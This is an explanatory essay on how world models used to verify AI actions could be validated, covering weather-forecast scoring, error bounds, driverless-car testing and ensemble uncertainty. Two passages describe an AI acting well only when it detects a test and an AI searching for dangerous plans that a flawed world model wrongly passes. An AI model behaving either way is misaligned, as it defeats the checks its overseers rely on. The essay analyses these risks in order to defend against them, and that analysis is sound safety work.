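# Substitutes for a forecasting record in validating AI-safety world models

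## World models in AI safety and the forecasting record they lack

In AI safety, a world model predicts how a given action would affect the world. Some researchers want a separate program to use such a model to check every action an advanced AI system proposes, and to block any action whose predicted effects would break a set of limits. The check can be no more reliable than the predictions. People trust weather models because forecasters have compared them with the actual weather daily for more than forty years. Nobody has a comparable record for a model of what a powerful AI would do to an open society. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, which differ a good deal in how much they can establish: comparing several models with one another, attaching error margins with a proven rate of containing the true outcome, having the system decline to act in unfamiliar conditions, searching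 for failures, and confining the AI to an environment small enough to describe in full.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides its approach into three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not. Both results depend on the world model being true.

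Suppose an AI runs the heating in a house, using a world model that predicts the indoor temperature from the boiler setting, the outdoor temperature and the heat lost through the walls. The specification is that no room falls below 5 °C, which would put the pipes at risk, or rises above 30 °C. The verifier checks every outdoor temperature from −20 °C to 35 °C and either proves that the AI keeps the rooms within these limits or finds a case where it does not. Even if the proof succeeds, the pipes could freeze one January night because somebody left a bedroom window open. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply only to a house with closed windows, because the world model leaves out heat lost through open ones.

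An engineer can add windows to the model of a house. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same in general: the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where possible err on the side of caution. They accept that for AI systems in contact with human users, the world economy or ecosystems, people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and will have to have a machine learn it. They place the ways of getting a world model on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked:

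- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and in the way the developers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, that is, of models that state what causes what and how likely each effect is. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
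- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of its dealings with people. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out Level 5 rigour for social phenomena, and they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. Their solution is for the model to list things a person might do, without probabilities, and for the verifier to pass an action only if it is safe in every listed case. In the house example, the pipes must survive whether the window is open or shut. The guarantee covers only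 the behaviours on the list, but a longer list leaves the system fewer actions that pass.

One objection is that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account, including how errors build up over a long plan, and that every other safety strategy also rests on beliefs about the world, only less openly. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This last reply seems right, but it shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the dangerous AI. It doesn't explain how people would recognise one, as they do in weather forecasting by scoring the forecasts.

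### How forecasters keep score

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when the day turns out dry, so forecasters need a way to grade probabilities. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a temperature forecast in the shape of a bell curve, centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record high is 40 °C. About 84% of the curve lies above 40 °C, so the forecast gives a new record a probability of about 0.84. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. This forecast scores (0.84 − 1)² = 0.026 if the record is broken and 0.84² = 0.706 if it isn't.

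A forecaster might hope to gain by shading the number. Suppose the true probability is q and the forecaster states p. The average score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. When q is 0.84, a forecaster who reports 0.84 averages 0.134, one who reports certainty averages 0.160, and one who always reports 50% averages 0.250. Statisticians call a score proper when stating the true probability gives the best average, as it does here.

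The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same for a whole curve. In effect it adds up the Brier scores for every threshold on the temperature scale. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F and an outcome x,

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz,

where the term 1{x ≤ z} is 0 for thresholds below the outcome and 1 from there upward. The result comes out in degrees, and for a forecast of a single number it is simply the absolute error. If the thermometer reaches 43 °C, the bell curve above scores about 1.45 °C and a bare forecast of 41 °C scores 2 °C.

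Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that an event with a forecast probability of 30% should happen in 30% of similar situations. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain for the date is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish tomorrow from the same date in any other year. A good average score doesn't ensure calibration, so forecasters check both the score and the calibration.

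### What the weather record supplies

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based weather models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each year its staff present a summary of the forecasts' performance to a technical committee, as Haiden and Chevallier describe in *Forecast performance 2025*. The full evaluation, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), includes curves that go back to 1981. A record like this provides five things: cases from real use, outcomes that nobody knew when the forecast was issued, a large number of forecasts, comparison with baselines, and early warning when performance declines.

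Weather forecasts are tested on whatever weather occurs, in places where it is hard to predict as well as places where it is easy. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that five-day temperature errors are about 70% larger in Siberia than in the US Midwest, although Siberian temperatures vary only 20% more. Forecasts are also issued before the outcome is known, so nobody can fit them to it. In ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), Linus Magnusson reviewed forecasts for the warmest summer on record in western Europe. For France, forecasts made two weeks ahead predicted the timing of the first three heatwaves but missed the fourth, in August.

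The value of having many forecasts is clearest for rare failures. Haiden and colleagues count a temperature forecast from the IFS ensemble (some fifty slightly different runs) as a large error when its CRPS exceeds 5 °C. Over twenty years, the share of such forecasts fell from about 7% to 3%, a change too small to detect in a few dozen cases.

Comparing a model's scores with a baseline shows whether the model is good or the year was easy to forecast. The simplest baseline is persistence, the forecast that conditions will stay as they are. Weather centres also exchange scores under common standards, and ECMWF compares its current model, the IFS, with forecasts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that it made by combining observations with an older version of the model. When the IFS's scores for rain began to fall in 2022, those of the ERA5 forecasts fell too, which suggested that the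 cause was the weather of those years rather than the model.

Noticing decay early has mattered most since machine learning arrived. In February 2025 ECMWF put into operation AIFS, a forecasting model that learns from past weather instead of solving equations of motion. It did very well at first. Then blobs of rain began to appear in its forecasts far from any real weather system, a fault that staff nicknamed "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) lists as one cause a new version of the IFS, which had changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS starts from, so they no longer matched the ones it had learned from. Routine scores also show a slower decline. Haiden and colleagues note that the machine-learned models lead the physics-based one by about a third of a forecast day, but that this lead tends to shrink unless someone retrains them on recent data. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues,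 2026) describes tests of several ways to adapt the training to the inputs from the next version of the IFS, due in May 2026. ECMWF ran the old and new systems side by side before it switched.

### Weather beyond the record

A model's validated domain is the range of conditions in which people have checked its predictions against outcomes. For AI weather models, record-breaking weather is at the edge of that domain, and specialists still disagree about how the models behave there.

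*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of events that broke the local heat, cold and wind records in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. According to Physics World, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, forecast too few records and underestimated the margin by which records were broken, with larger errors for larger margins. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, did better. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models tend to stay within extremes already observed, "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

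This reading has a statistical problem. All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one number for each place and time. Their developers trained them to keep the typical error small, which pulls each forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. The pull is towards the mean where training penalises squared error, as it did for GraphCast, and towards the median where it penalises absolute error, as it did for Pangu-Weather and FuXi. In the bell-curve example the mean and median coincide, and a perfect forecast of either would be 41 °C. That forecast is at least 2 °C too low on every day that reached 43 °C, and at least 3 °C too low on every day that reached 44 °C. The shortfall therefore grows with the margin even when the forecast uses all the information there is. HRES simulates a single course of the weather rather than an average, so it can forecast too high a temperature,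 and looking only at record days favours it. Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both make this objection. Both therefore tested AI ensembles, which produce many possible outcomes and so give a probability that the record will be broken.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, at two to ten days ahead. They used a form of CRPS that counts only values beyond the monthly record from 1979–2021, and applied it to every case so that false alarms also worsened the score. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the IFS by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. By ten days, the improvement had shrunk to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the four were 16 to 19% better than the IFS, and the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse.

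For heat, the two-day advantage rose to between 55 and 62% when the threshold was moved two standard deviations past the old record (measured by how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year). This is only weak evidence against a ceiling, because just 28 observed cases were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2, another of the AI ensembles, had an 18% worse CRPS than the IFS. Its better overall score came from putting less probability on extremes that did not happen, while the IFS forecast records this extreme about eight times as often as they occurred.

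Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, again over land in 2022, using two operational AI ensembles and records from 1979–2017. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the IFS's. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records exceeded every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat were also close to calibrated.

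All these figures depend on which dataset counts as the truth. Instruments do not cover every point of a global grid, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or the starting state of the HRES forecast. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES starting state for their main results. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES starting state contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, most of the AI advantage disappeared, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, an earlier AI model trained on ERA5 beat the IFS when scored against ERA5 and came last when scored against the HRES starting state. Switching from ERA5 to the HRES starting state also removed the lead that three of Van Velthoven's four ensembles had on heat at the record boundary, though the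 lead largely returned for records broken by a wider margin.

The two studies found opposite errors in the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecasts records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecasts deep records far too often, though the studies used different data and examined different depths. To resolve a discrepancy in their own results, Wessel and colleagues turned to 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, by 7 and 10% at three days and by 16 and 19% twelve hours later, when most of the world's land is in daylight.

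On balance, the October studies are more convincing about heat, and the claim of a general ceiling looks too strong. But Wessel and colleagues note that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and each group studied only one year. Even after four decades of scoring, with hundreds of thousands of cases available, researchers had to change the score, change the reference data and use thermometer readings to find out how these models perform just outside the familiar range.

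### Why AI safety cannot wait for such a record

A world model of a powerful AI's effects would face harder conditions in almost every respect. Weather repeats, and Wessel and colleagues had a new forecast every day for each of 351,848 land grid cells. The decisions that matter most for AI safety, such as whether to let a system manage a national power grid or run a laboratory, come up only a few times, and no two are much alike.

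Weather forecasters improved by being wrong thousands of times, which society could tolerate, but the failures that a safety check exists to prevent are too harmful to collect for a forecasting record. Rare disasters also barely affect average scores. Suppose that a certain kind of action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. By the formula above, a world model that puts the chance at zero has an average Brier score only 0.00000001 worse than one that gives it correctly, and it has the better record until the first catastrophe happens.

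Developers also replace AI systems within months, too soon for any one of them to build up a long record. Weather centres replace their models as well, but they can test a new one on past years. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran AI models on the weather of 2022, and the test was fair because that weather would have been the same whichever model had forecast it. An AI system's actions, however, change what happens next, so an older system's history shows the consequences of what it did but not what would have followed from the different actions its successor will take.

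People also adapt to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One could infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but this inference may not hold if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which people checked a model and those in which they use it. The two main kinds are covariate shift and dynamics shift. Write P(s, a) for how often situation s and action a occur together, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ follows from them. In a covariate shift, P(s, a) changes but P(s′ | s, a) stays the same. For example, the winter is colder than any in the heating controller's data, but the house loses heat as it always did. In a dynamics shift, P(s′ | s, a) changes.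 The same boiler setting on an equally cold night now leads to a different temperature because the owner has knocked down a wall, or the same manoeuvre on the road now draws a different response from other drivers. The old observations are still true after a covariate shift, though there may be few or none for the new situations, whereas a dynamics shift makes some of them false. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, since the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

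Users of a world model would want at least a warning when it is applied to situations unlike those in its data. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. A few hundred throws of an unfamiliar die would largely settle whether it is loaded, but if the die is fair, no number of throws would help predict the next one. In principle, a world model could represent epistemic uncertainty by combining many theories, each weighted by how well it fits the data. Calculating this exactly is usually infeasible, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in situations not covered by their training data.

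## How to tell a guarantee from reassurance

The substitutes for a forecasting record produce different kinds of results, including error margins, proofs and reports of failed attacks. Readers can compare them by asking which error each result bounds, with what probability, averaged over which cases, and under which premises.

Someone might claim that the world model in the heating controller is 99.9% accurate. If an error means a prediction more than 1 °C out, the claim does not bound the error that matters most, which is predicting a safe temperature for a room whose pipes then freeze. The 0.1% might be a measured rate, a proven limit, or a guess. If it is an average over every hour of the year, it allows almost nine hours of errors, which could all fall on the coldest night. The figure may also hold only while the thermometers work and the windows are shut.

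A guarantee is a stated bound on the probability of a stated error, and it follows from listed premises. A result that leaves any of the four questions open is therefore not a guarantee. If it does answer them, its worth depends on whether people can check the premises before they rely on it. Suppose the maker of the heating controller keeps a log of a million past predictions, with the temperatures that followed. The evidence about the controller could then fall into any of four grades:

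- An unconditional guarantee has no premises about the world. Somebody might prove that the program that sorts the log always puts the entries in order. This holds for the program as a piece of mathematics, though not for a computer with a faulty chip.
- A guarantee conditional on a checkable premise. An inspector draws 3,000 predictions from the log at random and finds no serious error. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 predictions in the log are seriously wrong. This requires a random draw and accurate thermometers, and the inspector can check both.
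- A guarantee conditional on an uncheckable premise. The inspector applies the same figure to next winter. The arithmetic is the same, but it now requires next winter's predictions to be as reliable as those in the log, which nobody can check in advance.
- Reassurance. Three experienced engineers spend a month looking for errors in the log and find none. This is a good reason to trust the controller more, but no bound follows from it, because nobody knows how likely the engineers were to find an error if there was one.

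A mathematical proof offers only reassurance if it doesn't bound the risk at the time of use. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a proof that an estimate will approach a correct bound on the probability of failure as a computer runs for longer. At any given moment, the estimate may still miss whole classes of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, put methods of this kind at 6 and 7, and hold that strong guarantees need at least 8. At 10, the verifier produces a proof short enough for people to read and check, but even that proof covers only what happens in the world model.

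### How errors accumulate over a plan

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for carrying a proof over from the model to the world. Suppose a plan has n steps, and there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a verifier has proved the plan safe in the model, the plan is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

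The model is correct at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is correct there, it is correct at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. Multiplying these n probabilities shows that the model is correct at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. In that case, events follow a course that the proof covers, so the plan is safe. The errors need not be independent, but the probability of error at each step must be at most ε whatever happened at the earlier steps. If this limit holds only for each step taken separately, the plan is guaranteed to be safe only with probability at least 1 − nε.

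With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 for ten steps, 0.90 for a hundred and about 0.37 for a thousand. The weaker bound, 1 − nε, reaches zero at a thousand steps. To be 99% sure of a thousand-step plan, a user needs an ε of about 1 in 100,000. The 0.37 is a lower bound, and the true probability can be higher because many errors do no harm. If the model predicts 19 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the pipes are fine. But to claim a higher probability, the user has to show which errors are harmless, and that takes more knowledge of the world.

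A model that lists possible outcomes is wrong when something not on the list happens. No single outcome proves a model wrong if it gives probabilities, so ε can instead bound the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. If the bound holds at every step, a plan that is certain to be safe in the model is again safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

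An obvious remedy is to verify shorter plans. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, and fresh observations at each renewal keep the model's earlier errors from feeding into its later predictions. But shortening the plans doesn't by itself reduce the risk over a whole deployment. A hundred ten-step plans, each with a bound of 0.99, have the same combined bound of 0.37. The overall risk falls only if the renewals lower ε or somebody notices the model's errors before they cause harm.

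### Where the error rate could come from

The formula takes ε as given. Making the predictions vaguer can make ε small. A model that allows for any indoor temperature between −50 °C and 60 °C will hardly ever be wrong, but no heating plan will pass the verifier. For a well-understood machine, ε might come from physics and the known tolerances of the parts. Experts could also estimate ε, but then the result of (1 − ε)ⁿ is still an opinion. The remaining way to get ε is to count errors in past use.

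Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that happy result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time, and so solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 steps without an error to support an ε of 0.001, and about 300,000 to support an ε of 0.00001.

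The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. If developers test a hundred systems whose rates are all just above 3/n, about five will pass, and the certificate will be wrong for all five. Calculating the probability that a given system is safe also requires knowing how common unsafe systems were among those tested. Such a result therefore includes two probabilities, the failure rate and the confidence level, and people who quote it often leave out the confidence level.

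Choosing the cases is even harder, because testers measure errors on some set of steps, but the AI chooses which steps to take. Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 dangerous plans, the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for 1 in 1,000 of them, and the verifier blocks the rest. The AI can then carry out ten plans, all of them dangerous, despite the model's low error rate. An ε averaged over typical actions therefore gives no protection against a system that searches for actions the model predicts are safe.

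### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

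Even this is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles and would pass the test only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to be more than four times as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is low, would require 96 deaths. If the cars are about as safe as people, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. More frequent failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse.

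Ten years later, Waymo has driven about that far. Its taxis, which operate in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and by the same method a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The evidence on ordinary crashes is already strong. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles over some 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be luck. But most of this record comes from carrying passengers, so it came too late to inform the decision to put the cars into service. Kalra and Paddock were right that test-driving could not settle the question before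 the cars went on sale.

The miles also support a guarantee only if they can be pooled. Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, lists several possible problems. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that each software update or change in the surroundings might make earlier experience irrelevant. The human rate is also hard to establish, so companies can choose a flattering one, for example by comparing their cars' easy miles with a human average that includes hard ones. And a good average can hide places where the risk is concentrated. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin may be one.

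A new general-purpose AI system fits the premises much less well than a taxi does, partly because it is unclear what counts as a trial. One mile of driving is somewhat like another, but an AI system may write an email in one task and reconfigure a server in the next. Trials are also seldom independent. If a tester runs 3,000 tasks that are really 30 kinds of task with 100 variations each, and the system either handles a kind or doesn't, there are only 30 independent trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 10% instead of 0.1%.

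The tester also has to recognise failures. A crash is obvious, but a subtle software flaw might not do damage until a year later. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system might also detect features found only in tests and behave well while they are present. Its failure rate in testing would then be no guide to its failure rate in use, and more trials would not help. Unlike a car's developers, developers of advanced AI can't reasonably rule this out, so the rule of three gives them, at best, a guarantee that depends on a premise they can't check, that the system isn't behaving differently because it is being tested.

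### The dispute over formal verification

If testing can't supply the bound, perhaps proof can. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. The system's surroundings often matter to the proof, so engineers describe them as well. As Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), they write a specification E of the environment in order to make their assumptions explicit. They then prove

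E, M ⊨ P,

which means that the system M has the property P when it operates in E. If M is a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model does the work of E.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the physical landing or the effect of a short circuit on the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of the risk. Dickson argues that engineers' models of physical systems such as bridges give estimates, never guarantees.

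In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that if you prove a system safe relative to a world model, you haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because you still have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

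Dalrymple and colleagues fall back on the argument that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to list the assumptions behind their risk figures, and regulators can then challenge those assumptions.

Some of the criticism is mistaken. Dickson assumes the advocates promise a failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also allows a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson also assumes that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a prediction that the temperature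 will stay below 50 °C can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the virus, it might be enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a safety check can be useful even if it rejects some safe products.

Ammann is right that the model needn't be exact. But it does have to include everything relevant that could happen, and the virus example shows how easily something gets left out. In one of Dickson's own examples, someone uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so it never has to pass through the membrane as a virus does. Somebody could then be harmed even though the proof that no protein lets a virus through the membrane was valid. Nothing inside a model reveals what its builders forgot to include, so Hatfield-Dodds's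 objection stands, and the proof can't make anyone more confident in the world model.

Every method rests on assumptions, including testing, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation has premises too. That answers anyone who would reject proofs in favour of testing, but it does not show that a world model's premises are as likely to be true as those of a simpler method, and a model of how a society reacts to an AI would contain a great many. The world model still has the advantage that its premises are written down. If the heating model assumes that all windows are closed, an inspector can open one. Threat modelling needs the same knowledge of what could go wrong, and a verifier can check every combination of the listed dangers, which people working by hand would not manage.

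Written premises can also be monitored while the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only if its premises are true. How much it helps depends on how quickly an error causes harm. A room takes hours to freeze, so a thermometer gives plenty of warning that a window is open. But if the first sign of an error is the release of a pathogen, monitoring detects the error too late to prevent the release.

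The two sides are closer on where verification fits. Dickson expects it to keep making cars and drones safer, and Ammann recommends it for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as the control of electrical grids. Ammann considers it a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do in ways that don't average out. Engineers can test many premises about a grid before they connect an AI to it, but nobody can test beforehand how people will respond to a new AI system, so a proof that depends on such premises is only as reliable as the beliefs behind them.

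## Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a model does not know

Developers who have no outcomes to score a world model against can still compare it with other models trained for the same task. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among the models' predictions. Developers hope the models will differ where, and only where, the data leave the answer open, so that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

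### How an ensemble works

Suppose the makers of the heating controller train five neural networks on the same log of past temperatures. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Given a situation s and an action a, network i outputs a bell curve for the next temperature, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The log holds thousands of ordinary winter nights, so the five means for one of them might be 18.9, 19.0, 19.0, 19.0 and 19.1 °C. For a night at −25 °C, colder than any in the log, they might be 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18 °C.

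The ensemble's prediction is the average of the means, written μ̄. Its variance has two parts:

(1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first part is the noise that the networks predict, for example from people opening doors, and more data would not remove it. The second part is the disagreement, whose square root is about 0.06 °C on the ordinary night and 2 °C on the very cold one. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) gives this variance in an equivalent form and compares it with several other measures of an ensemble's uncertainty.

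If two networks predict 12 °C and 18 °C, at least one of them is wrong by 3 °C or more, whatever the temperature turns out to be. If all five predict 19 °C, they could all be wrong by any amount. For an outcome y,

(1/N) Σ (μᵢ − y)² = (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − y)².

The left side is the networks' average squared error. It can't be smaller than the disagreement, which is the first term on the right. The last term is the squared error of the ensemble's own prediction, which is the prediction people would act on. The disagreement puts no limit on that error.

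### Disagreement as a penalty

Much of the evidence comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings. The program trains a world model on the recordings and then tries out policies, or rules for choosing actions, inside the model. A policy can do well there just because the model's errors favour it. In May 2020 two groups published methods that use an ensemble to discourage this.

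Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ is a weight. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the real environment is at least as high as its return in the model with the lowered rewards, provided that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every situation and action. The proof adds up how much each wrong step in a rollout could change the rewards that follow.

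This requires a large penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. One wrong step can change the discounted sum of later rewards by up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so if u bounds the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states, λ has to be γ/(1 − γ) = 99. Even a distance of 0.01 then leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward a step can bring.

Since nobody knows the true error, the working version of MOPO replaces u with the largest σᵢ in the ensemble and lets the user choose λ. This σᵢ is the noise that one network predicts, and it can be large even when all the means agree. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", but MOPO scored higher than a similar method with no penalty in 11 of 12 tests on simulated robots. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, although the recordings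 came from robots rewarded for running straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty and 2,312 for the best run in the recordings.

### Disagreement as a stopping rule

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, stop the rollout instead. They call a situation and action "known" if it is possible to guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states is at most α. Anything else sends the rollout into a state called HALT, which it never leaves and which brings a large negative reward at every step. If the starting conditions are known exactly and no reward exceeds R in size, the model can overstate a policy's true return by at most

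2γRα/(1 − γ)².

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, that is 19.8, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100.

In the working version, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and take the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold that the user tunes, the situation counts as unknown. In their experiments, a policy's return inside the cautious model never rose much above its return in the simulator that stood in for reality, while policies trained without the safeguard often got worse after a few hundred rounds of training. But nothing connects the threshold to α. Lu and colleagues describe this as a breakdown between theory and practice, and it affects both methods. The theorems' guarantees depend on a bound on the model's error, and developers use ensembles because they lack that bound.

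### Ranking errors and stating their size

Disagreement might indicate only which predictions are worse, or also how wrong they are. Suppose the networks' spread is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 °C on three nights and the errors are 1, 2 and 3 °C. The spread ranks the nights correctly but is ten times too small. A reward penalty would still work, because the user can make λ ten times larger. But a verifier that has to show the pipes will not freeze needs the actual size of the error.

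Researchers usually use Spearman's correlation to measure how well disagreement ranks cases by error. It is 1 if disagreement and error put the cases in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. To check whether the disagreement is the right size, they measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a given band around the prediction. If errors follow a bell curve with the stated standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation (the one-sigma band) and about 95% within two.

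Lu and colleagues tested how well ensemble disagreement ranks a model's errors on two simulated robots. On recordings made under other policies, the ensemble's standard deviation had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.82 for a two-legged runner and 0.79 for a one-legged hopper. On policies whose returns the model had greatly overestimated, the correlation was 0.61 for the runner and 0.79 for the hopper. The uncertainty measures tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the training data, and some gave high certainty to cases far from any recording. That is fine if the model is accurate there, but it means that low disagreement doesn't show that a situation is familiar. The simulated physics stayed the same, so every shift in these tests was a covariate shift.

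### Recalibration

If an ensemble's bands are too narrow, past outcomes can show how much to widen them. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use outcomes that the model has not trained on. For each probability p, they count how many outcomes fell below the value that the model gave them probability p of falling below. They fit a rising curve R to these counts and replace every stated p with R(p). If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% values, the procedure relabels those as 80% values, and the new 95% values are higher.

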